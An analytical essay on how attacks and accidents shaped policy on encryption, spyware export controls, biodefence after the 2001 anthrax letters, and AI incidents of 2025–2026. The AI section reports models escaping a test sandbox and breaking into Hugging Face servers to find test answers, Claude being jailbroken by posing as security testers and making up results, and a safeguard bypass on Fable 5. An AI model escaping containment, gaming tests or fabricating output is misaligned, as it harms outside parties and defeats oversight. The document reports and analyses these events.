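In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock an iPhone used by one of them, Syed Farook. It obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help guess the passcode. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* suggests the case was the first time many Americans had discussed encryption at dinner. Apple refused, and in March 2016 the FBI withdrew its request because an outside company had sold it a way into the phone. Two senators drafted a bill that would have forced companies to decrypt data for the courts, but Congress never voted on it.

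The FBI built up its capabilities on a small scale in the San Bernardino case, and the NSA had already been doing so on a much larger one. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme of about $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial products so that the agency could read what they protected. After losing the public argument over encryption, the government seems to have put more money into getting round it in secret, so the effects of the September 11 attacks would not have been visible in the law.

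An attack can also strengthen the case for encryption. In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese government hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several large US telephone companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, the private communications of some people in politics and government, and information about court-ordered surveillance. A 1994 law had required telephone companies to make their networks easy for the police to tap, which made their wiretap systems an obvious target for foreign spies.

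The government had once controlled encryption as a weapon, but that December, in response to the spying, the federal cyber security agency, CISA, advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. It told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it. An FBI official also advised the public to use encrypted messaging, though the bureau still wanted companies to be able to decrypt messages for a court.

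Other responses to Salt Typhoon were less durable. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies were legally required to secure their networks against intruders, but its new leadership cancelled the ruling that November. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members while it was investigating the intrusions. The British government reportedly ordered Apple in January 2025 to give it access to users' encrypted backups, weeks after CISA's advice. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain.

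### Spyware and the Wassenaar controls

The company that helped the FBI in 2016 belonged to an industry that also sold to much harsher governments. From 2011, journalists and researchers found that police states had acquired European surveillance products. Security services in Bahrain had apparently used FinFisher, a program from the Anglo-German company Gamma, against activists. Moroccan journalists and a dissident in the United Arab Emirates received spyware made by Hacking Team, an Italian firm.

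These misuse incidents did lead to restrictions. In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added items related to "intrusion software" to their control list. Such software evades a computer's defences to take its data or change how it runs. The new controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not cover the software itself, because victims would then have needed a licence to send a sample abroad for analysis.

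The wording about technical knowledge caused the trouble, because a researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove that it is real and may need to explain it to a company in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences and that the rules would make it harder to protect its users. That autumn Hewlett-Packard found the legal position too complicated and pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers would have revealed flaws so that manufacturers could fix them.

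The department abandoned its draft and asked the other members to reopen the text. Experts including Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft strategist, joined the American delegation. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The United States put the controls into force, with a broad exception for security work, in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to them.

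In this case, misuse led to a restriction, and people who needed the technology for defence narrowed it. As with the chemical and nuclear export rules, the governments that adopted the controls were not the ones under threat. The victims were dissidents, who could not build up capabilities of their own in response. The effect of the controls also depended heavily on how willing governments were to refuse licences. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and did not withdraw it until 2016. In between, somebody hacked the company and published its files, and criminals were using its exploits within days. Two years later, Russian hackers similarly used a stolen NSA tool in the NotPetya attack.

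### NSO Group

The United States has also acted against individual companies, including the Israeli firm NSO Group. NSO makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner touching anything and then read messages before the phone encrypts them. NSO sells only to governments, with the Israeli defence ministry's approval. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported that NSO's customers had targeted journalists, activists and politicians around the world.

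That November the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that American firms now need a licence to supply either company with technology, and that the department will normally refuse one under a "presumption of denial". The listing doesn't restrict NSO's sales, but it still frightened off lenders and customers. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris gave up an attempt to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. In 2023 President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression.

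NSO survived, and American investors took control of it in 2025 and appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman. In January 2026 it was still on the Commerce Department's Entity List and was campaigning to get off it. In September 2026 some members of Congress asked the department to add Appin, an Indian company accused of hacking for hire, according to Techdirt's *entity list* page.

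The US government kept buying such tools. Before the listing, the FBI had paid for a licence to test Pegasus, and in August 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded competitor of NSO.

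## Biodefence after the anthrax letters of 2001

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress passed strict laws on who could handle germs that might serve as weapons. It also funded so much research on these germs that far more people ended up handling them.

### The letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The attack killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two of the dead were postal workers. The notes inside carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America", so al-Qaeda was an obvious suspect.

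The United States was badly prepared. By the time doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October, nine people had caught the disease without anyone recognising it. Over the next three months a network of public laboratories had to test more than 120,000 samples. A contaminated mail centre in New Jersey did not reopen until March 2005.

### How much the government spent

Much of the new money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a federal agency that funds medical research. Its biodefence research budget rose from about $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004, according to Leonard Cole's ten-year review for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Harris (2008), in *The Killers in the Lab*, gives a much lower starting figure of $53 million but the same later figure of $1.6 billion. Harris counted research on bioweapons agents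 across the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes NIAID. Most of the increase came in a single year, from $270 million in 2002 to $1.75 billion in 2003, according to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*.

Estimates of total federal spending vary more, because they cover different periods and kinds of money. Scientific American counted $41 billion by 2008 for protecting civilians, spread over seven departments and agencies. ProPublica counted $48 billion for all biodefence by the end of that year, including $20 billion for research. Leitenberg, in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, reports that Congress had appropriated $64 billion by 2009, though agencies may not yet have spent all of it. Cole's review puts spending over the decade at about $60 billion, of which about $12 billion went to programmes solely for biodefence. The rest also served other purposes,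 such as public health.

Some increase would probably have come without the letters. Harris notes that spending had begun to rise slowly in the 1990s, after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use germs as weapons. September 11 had also made Congress willing to pay for almost any defence against terrorism, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 gave it another reason to fund research on dangerous viruses. But a sixfold rise in one year is far steeper than the earlier trend. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traced the growth in laboratories directly to the letters.

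### Vaccines, stockpiles and air samplers

Part of the money went to protective measures. The Strategic National Stockpile holds antibiotics, vaccines and other supplies that the government can deliver to a disaster site within hours. In 2004 Congress set up Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years, to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

Under the first BioShield contract, the government promised $877 million to VaxGen, a small company that had never successfully made a vaccine, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The vaccine turned out to be unstable, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. Another programme, BioWatch, spent $534 million on a surveillance system that included air samplers in more than 30 cities. In 2010 a committee convened by the National Academy of Sciences found that BioWatch faced serious technical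 and operational problems.

NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, promised in 2002 to produce a vaccine and drugs against each of about two dozen bioweapons diseases within ten years. Six years later, no company was manufacturing any of these vaccines or drugs. One scientist told Scientific American that Fauci had accepted this goal from the White House to keep another department from getting the job.

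Other purchases turned out better. The government paid the Danish company Bavarian Nordic to develop a safer smallpox vaccine in case terrorists released the virus. No such attack happened, but in 2022 health departments used the vaccine against an outbreak of mpox, a related disease. The national stockpile fell short in 2020, when it held far too few masks for the COVID pandemic.

When these programmes failed, they wasted money but, unlike the laboratories, gave almost nobody a better means of attack.

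### More laboratories and more people

Biologists work at four levels of biosafety. Level 3 is for work with germs that can cause deadly disease when inhaled, including the more hazardous work with anthrax. Level 4 is for work with germs such as Ebola, which often have no treatment. Staff at this level wear air-supplied suits or handle the germs inside sealed cabinets. Laboratories at these two levels are called high-containment laboratories.

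Officials had a real reason to want more of them, since the existing ones had struggled to test samples in 2001. State governments used preparedness money to build laboratories that could diagnose an attack, which is mainly a protective purpose. But the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, a 2009 report for Congress, warned that high-containment laboratories could also be a source of materials or training for an attacker. GAO collected the best available figures:

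| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 4 laboratories in operation** | 5 in 2004 | 7 in June 2009, with 13 expected |
| **Level 3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)** | 415 in 2004 | 1,362 in 2008 |
| **State public health laboratories at level 3** | 69 in 2001 | 139 in 2003 |
| **People with CDC approval for access to listed germs** | 8,335 in 2004 | 10,365 in 2008 |
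| **CDC inspectors** | 25 in 2004 | 28 in 2008 |
| **CDC budget for this oversight** | $14.2 million in 2004 | $12.1 million in 2008 |

The figures for level 3 laboratories exaggerate the growth. An institution could count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. The number of registered institutions rose only from 150 to 242, and the number of people with approval, which included maintenance, security and computer staff, rose by about a quarter.

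The number of people with access to these germs had probably grown faster before 2004. Cole's review cites an estimate that about 700 people had ready access just before the letters. By 2008, more than 14,000 had approval from the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. The comparison is rough because institutions did not have to register fully until November 2003.

Counts of level 4 laboratories also differ. GAO told Congress in 2007 that there were 15, up from three in 2000, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Dingell Uneasy About Biosafety Labs' Proliferation* (2007). The 15 seem to have included unfinished laboratories.

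No agency knew how many level 3 laboratories the country had, because those without listed germs did not have to register. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none was responsible for tracking all the laboratories or assessing their total risk. Each agency had built what it thought it needed, without anyone assessing national needs. By April 2004, NIH had announced plans for 20 times its existing level 4 space. John La Montagne, NIAID's deputy director, admitted he did not know whether the country needed "six times more, 12 times more or 100 times more". Even Tara O'Toole, a prominent advocate of biodefence, told ProPublica that it was unclear what the country would do with all the new laboratories.

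Building laboratories creates demand for more research. The Congressional Research Service reported that universities built high-containment space to compete for federal grants, and warned that agencies might ask for bigger research budgets to justify the cost of running their new buildings. A build-up that began as a response to an attack can therefore continue long after fear of another attack has faded.

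### Studying possible weapons

Some of the new research was closer to offence. The Department of Homeland Security built a centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the Army already had its main biodefence laboratory. One part of the centre analyses germs to help identify attackers. Another assesses biological threats. This work, often called threat characterisation, can involve testing what an enemy's weapon might do.

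This kind of work had started before the letters. In early September 2001, The New York Times reported that US agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. The letters made such projects easier to defend politically.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or possessing germ weapons but allows defensive research. In Jervis's terms, these defensive means may look like offensive ones to other countries. Leitenberg cites a method for producing and spreading anthrax powder, which scientists from the CDC and an Army proving ground published around 2008. He argues that if Americans had found the same document in Iraq before the war, they would probably have treated it as proof of a weapons programme.

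The evidence that other governments responded in kind is weaker. Leitenberg points out that the number of national biodefence programmes rose from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007, but eight of those years came before the letters. American officials also urged their allies to do more, and many European officials were not persuaded that an attack was imminent. In open research on anthrax, the United States widened its lead, publishing about 2.5 times as many papers as the next country in 2000 and more than 12 times as many in 2007. These figures do not look much like a race, although other countries may have reacted in secret.

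The letters did not lead to new international limits either. In July 2001 the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspectors could expose its biodefence secrets. That December it proposed ending the negotiations.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

For years, investigators did not know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an American had sent the letters. They spent more than 600,000 hours on the case. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory. He had died of an overdose the week before, as prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment.

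The Department of Justice closed the case in 2010 and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. New genetic tests had linked the spores in the letters to RMR-1029, a flask of anthrax that Ivins had created and maintained. Investigators said they had ruled out everybody else with access to it. They also pointed to Ivins's late nights in the laboratory before each mailing.

Investigators thought Ivins's motive was fear that the government would phase out the anthrax vaccine programme. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* quotes them as saying that the programme was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks. If they were right, Ivins expected an attack to produce a build-up, and it did. But Ivins died without standing trial, which makes his motive especially hard to prove. His lawyer said there was no evidence, and Rush Holt, the congressman from the district where the letters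 were posted, doubted that the case would have stood up in court.

At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the science and published its findings in 2011. The committee agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered them. It found no sign that the sender had added a chemical to make the powder spread more easily. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch. If the spores did come from the flask, somebody must have grown them again before mailing them.

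The committee could not tell how much skill the sender had needed, and thought the work could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

The spores almost certainly descended from laboratory stocks, whoever mailed them. Scientists had isolated the Ames strain from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent it to the Army, which shared it with other laboratories, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain. Leitenberg cites a study of twentieth-century cases which found that laboratories and culture collections were the favourite source for terrorists and criminals, and that insiders carried out most of the thefts.

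By the time the FBI named Ivins, an insider, the government had spent seven years preparing mainly for attacks by outsiders and had given thousands more people the kind of access he had.

### The select-agent laws

Congress did try to control that access. A 1996 law, passed after the Oklahoma City bombing, had already created a list of *select agents*, which are germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. But the law regulated only their transfer. A laboratory that never shipped or received anthrax could keep it without telling the government.

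The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess biological agents of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. It also barred certain people, including those with some criminal records, from receiving or transporting select agents. A 2002 law required every institution that held select agents to register, write a security plan and accept unannounced inspections. Everyone with access had to pass an FBI background check.

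About 200 institutions destroyed their select agents or gave them away rather than register under these rules. By April 2009 the CDC had referred 48 institutions to the health department's inspector general over possible violations, and the inspector general had fined 13 of them a total of about $2 million. An earlier investigation had found that 11 of 15 universities did not fully follow the rules.

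The checks were also poorly suited to someone like Ivins, who had worked for the Army since 1980. They covered criminal convictions and long involuntary stays in psychiatric hospitals. A review panel later concluded that Ivins had a long history of mental illness, but the Army laboratory had relied partly on staff to report their own problems.

Some scientists feared the rules would do more harm than good. According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that the rules could hinder research on treatments and leave society more vulnerable. In 2010 M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a test of this concern. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, using an ordinary hospital bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as a control.

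After 2002, more scientists published on anthrax and Ebola, more newcomers entered each year, and more institutions worked together. International collaboration increased on Ebola but fell in one part of anthrax research, surprisingly the part that did not use live, dangerous bacteria. Authors also left these select-agent fields faster than before, which did not happen in the control field.

The cost per paper about doubled for Ebola and rose about fivefold for anthrax. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists published 17 anthrax papers per million dollars of funding before 2002 and only three afterwards. Researchers blamed paperwork and the cost of guards and cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that new staff now waited six to nine months for clearance, up from about one month in 1998.

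The laws probably explain only part of this fall in efficiency. When a field's budget multiplies within a year or two, much of the money goes to equipment and inexperienced teams, so papers per dollar would probably fall even without new rules. The restrictions made the work slower and more expensive, but the field still grew because the new money more than made up for them.

The select-agent programme is still in force and now also covers synthetic DNA and RNA that somebody could use to make a listed virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the programme includes whole genomes but not shorter pieces.

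### Whether the spending made Americans safer

Many critics think the build-up raised the risk it was supposed to reduce. Harris wrote that the biodefence programme "risks creating the very threat it is meant to fight". Klotz and Sylvester (2009) argue in *Biohazard* that the race for countermeasures may have made an attack more likely and international cooperation harder. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told Scientific American that everyone with access was a potential source of another attack like the one in 2001.

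Leitenberg argues that no terrorist group had mastered even basic microbiology, and that al-Qaeda's attempt to make anthrax weapons in Afghanistan failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain. American officials had assessed how bad an attack could be, but not how likely anyone was to carry one out. Leitenberg adds that their warnings may have given terrorists the idea. In a 1999 message, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy such weapons were to make.

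Defenders of the spending had some good replies. Michael Kurilla, a research director at NIAID, said that the country was "much better off", and cited new smallpox and anthrax vaccines. Cole, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, credited the programme with the stockpile, a better understanding of the immune system and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and cited an analysis of the proposed 2012 budget that found 90% of the money had uses beyond biodefence. Cole accepted that more laboratories meant a greater chance of an accident and that the government had wasted millions, but thought it an exaggeration to say that the country had become less safe overall.

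Research on the 1918 influenza virus is hard to count simply as a benefit. It helped scientists understand why some influenza is so deadly, but it also meant bringing back a virus that had killed tens of millions of people.

In December 2008, a congressional commission warned that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, most likely a biological one. No mass-casualty biological attack took place in that period. This counts against the estimate, but it does not show whether terrorists were incapable of such an attack or better defences discouraged them.

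The critics' worst fears have not come true either. Harris lists several accidents, including a 2004 shipment of live anthrax to a children's hospital research laboratory and infections among researchers in Boston and Texas. None started an outbreak, and investigators have not linked any later bioterror attack to the new laboratories. Such disasters are rare, though, so a couple of decades without one does not prove that the extra risk was small.

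The two sides disagree mainly about how much handling of dangerous germs protection requires. Harris wanted to keep biodefence but concentrate it in fewer laboratories and look for treatments that work against many diseases, since most of that research needs no deadly germs until its last stages. The government could probably have achieved most of the protection that Kurilla and Cole praised with a much smaller increase in access to dangerous germs.

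### The pause on gain-of-function research

A series of accidents in 2014 led to a very different response. In June, CDC scientists sent out anthrax they wrongly believed they had killed, and dozens of workers may have been exposed. In July, a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory near Washington, and the CDC revealed that it had accidentally mixed a deadly bird flu virus into a milder sample. The CDC responded by halting shipments of dangerous materials from its high-containment laboratories. A few days later, GAO reported again that nobody was in charge of overseeing such laboratories nationally, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

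In October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists to pause existing work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later let about half of them continue.

None of the accidents had involved such an experiment. But scientists had been arguing about the research since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, and opponents were already campaigning for limits. The accidents helped those opponents, much as the anthrax letters had helped people who wanted more biodefence. This time there was no attacker to prepare for, so officials had little reason to respond by expanding the research.

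The pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years, while the restrictions that followed the anthrax letters have lasted more than twenty. It applied only to federally funded research, and the government lifted it in December 2017 after creating a panel to review risky proposals. The panel went on to review only a handful.

The dispute over whether a laboratory leak caused COVID revived the demand for limits on dangerous research. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy for reviewing such research. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer. The White House had given its science office 120 days to write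 the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one.

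## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and the responses to them

Governments have so far reacted more to demonstrations and accidents than to attacks that used AI. In 2025 and 2026, people used models from the AI company Anthropic to spy, steal and extort, and Anthropic mostly handled these cases itself. The White House intervened after Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at hacking. Congress began to address the subject seriously after models from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI broke into another company's servers without being instructed to.

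### The espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, a group sponsored by the Chinese government had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

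This was a misuse incident. The hackers chose the targets and approved the important steps, but Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They got it to do this by posing as security firm employees who were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving permission. Claude also made up some results, such as login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output.

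Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems used to detect dangerous requests. It kept selling Claude Code, arguing that defenders needed the same abilities. None of the main US government measures of 2026 began as a response to this campaign.

The method spread anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted it, and that anyone could download software that does much of the same job.

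### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The announcement was a capability demonstration, since nobody had used the model in an attack.

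Anthropic staged access to the model, keeping it from the public and giving it to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits presumably cost the company less than their face value, and introduced large customers to a product they would later have to pay for.

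In the same announcement, Anthropic argued for racing even as it held back one model. It wrote that the new hacking abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Anthropic always meant the restriction to be temporary and planned to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. On 2 June it offered access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and some biological requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's first Mythos-class model for general use. The public had waited two months for a model of this class. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, which made the more advanced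 hacking abilities available to many more people.

OpenAI was moving in the same direction. Also in April, it published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for spreading AI-powered defence. The trade site ITPro reported that by June the company was preparing a limited release of the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. OpenAI had probably started this work before it heard of Mythos, so the timing is weak evidence that one company's demonstration caused another's build-up.

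### The executive order of 2 June

The announcement of Mythos led the White House to speed up AI policy work that had already begun, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Some officials wanted strict rules. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins's *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must.

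The draft order was milder, asking developers to give the government access to certain models up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). President Trump was due to sign it in late May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and worried that it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had objected in person to the 90-day period. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut it to 30 days, which Sacks called a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". The White House had weakened a proposed restriction at least partly out of concern about competition with China.

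Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports described the 30 days simply as a period before the model's release. If a company released its model to partners first, as in Project Glasswing, the government would see it well before the public did. The order sets no date from which to count back the 30 days if a company releases its model to everyone at once.

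The order makes participation voluntary at every step. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", submit it for testing and help choose the partners who get early access, but there is no penalty for refusing. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that was dangerous only because of the biological information it could provide would not be covered.

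Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority for a licensing system, but Congress can still create one, and the government keeps the powers it holds under other laws.

Most of the remaining text deals with defence. Within 30 days, agencies had to prioritise protecting government networks and expand programmes that offer AI-enabled defensive tools. They also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain such tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A new clearinghouse would coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which restricts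 how AI is used rather than the technology itself.

These are mainly protective measures, although giving frontier models to more organisations also spreads a dual-use capability. The order provided no new money but directed the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds to spare for AI that detects flaws. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, links the order to a national strategy that calls for using American cyber capabilities in "both offensive and defensive missions". But that strategy dates from March, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos.

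The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary programme to evaluate models before release, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, asked what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing system, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign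 employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. This too was a capability demonstration, since nobody had used the technique in an attack, and its importance was in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest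 in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, including an OpenAI model already on sale, so others could check the claim.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

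Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give it early access to important new models and their safeguards
- to report serious jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) and patterns of misuse quickly
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

According to Cybersecurity News, the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's promises when it lifted the controls, and it reserved the right to bring them back. Bove thought the market had otherwise returned to its previous state. Unlike the American controls on encryption, which lasted for decades, these controls lasted 18 days. They restricted who could use the models but not what Anthropic could train next, although losing access for foreign employees may have slowed its research a little.

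OpenAI had a similar experience. The government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the broadcaster DW, and OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins worried about how the government had acted. If officials improvise a ban whenever they hear of a danger, the next company to find one in its own model may decide not to tell them. They also feared that a government without prepared options would have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing. Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and fair process set out in law.

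### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible.

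This looked like an attack to Hugging Face, but it was an accident, because nobody had directed the models to do it. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien contrast it with the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets and supervised the work. Anthropic disclosed four similar accidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

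OpenAI's response is the clearest example from these two years of an incident slowing the development of frontier models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, calls the episode a "warning shot". The company locked away the research model mainly responsible, moved staff to security and alignment work, and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. By late August some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. No law required these steps, but the accident had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems that the company needed to fix before it could safely continue.

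The pause kept OpenAI from releasing new models only briefly. Its next generation, Astra, was still "upcoming" on 26 August, and the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

Others thought OpenAI had used its failure to promote its models. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, points out that the company attributed the escape to its models' capabilities, although it had switched off safeguards and built a test environment that leaked. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face, the victim, access to the same models for its defence, which made it a user of the product. Klonick wanted Congress to require incident reports, outside audits and liability for damage. The case for these measures does not depend on the models being extraordinarily powerful.

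OpenAI's own findings support part of this criticism. The company concluded that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. But carelessness was not the whole explanation, because the models had also found several previously unknown flaws.

### The industry's appeal for more defence

The accident also gave companies a reason to argue for spreading AI more widely. On 24 July many companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source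 AI*, describes the letter and the alliance as a "full-court press".

These companies could cite Hugging Face, which had investigated the break-in with open-source models and reported that the safeguards on the leading commercial models had hindered its work. But open models were only about three to six months behind closed ones, and users can sometimes remove the open models' safeguards. A model that helps a victim investigate an intrusion can help an attacker carry one out. Nvidia also sells the chips that such models run on.

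The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for testing models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 9 September the White House had still not published it, and more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release. Without the framework, outsiders could not judge how much the companies had agreed to.

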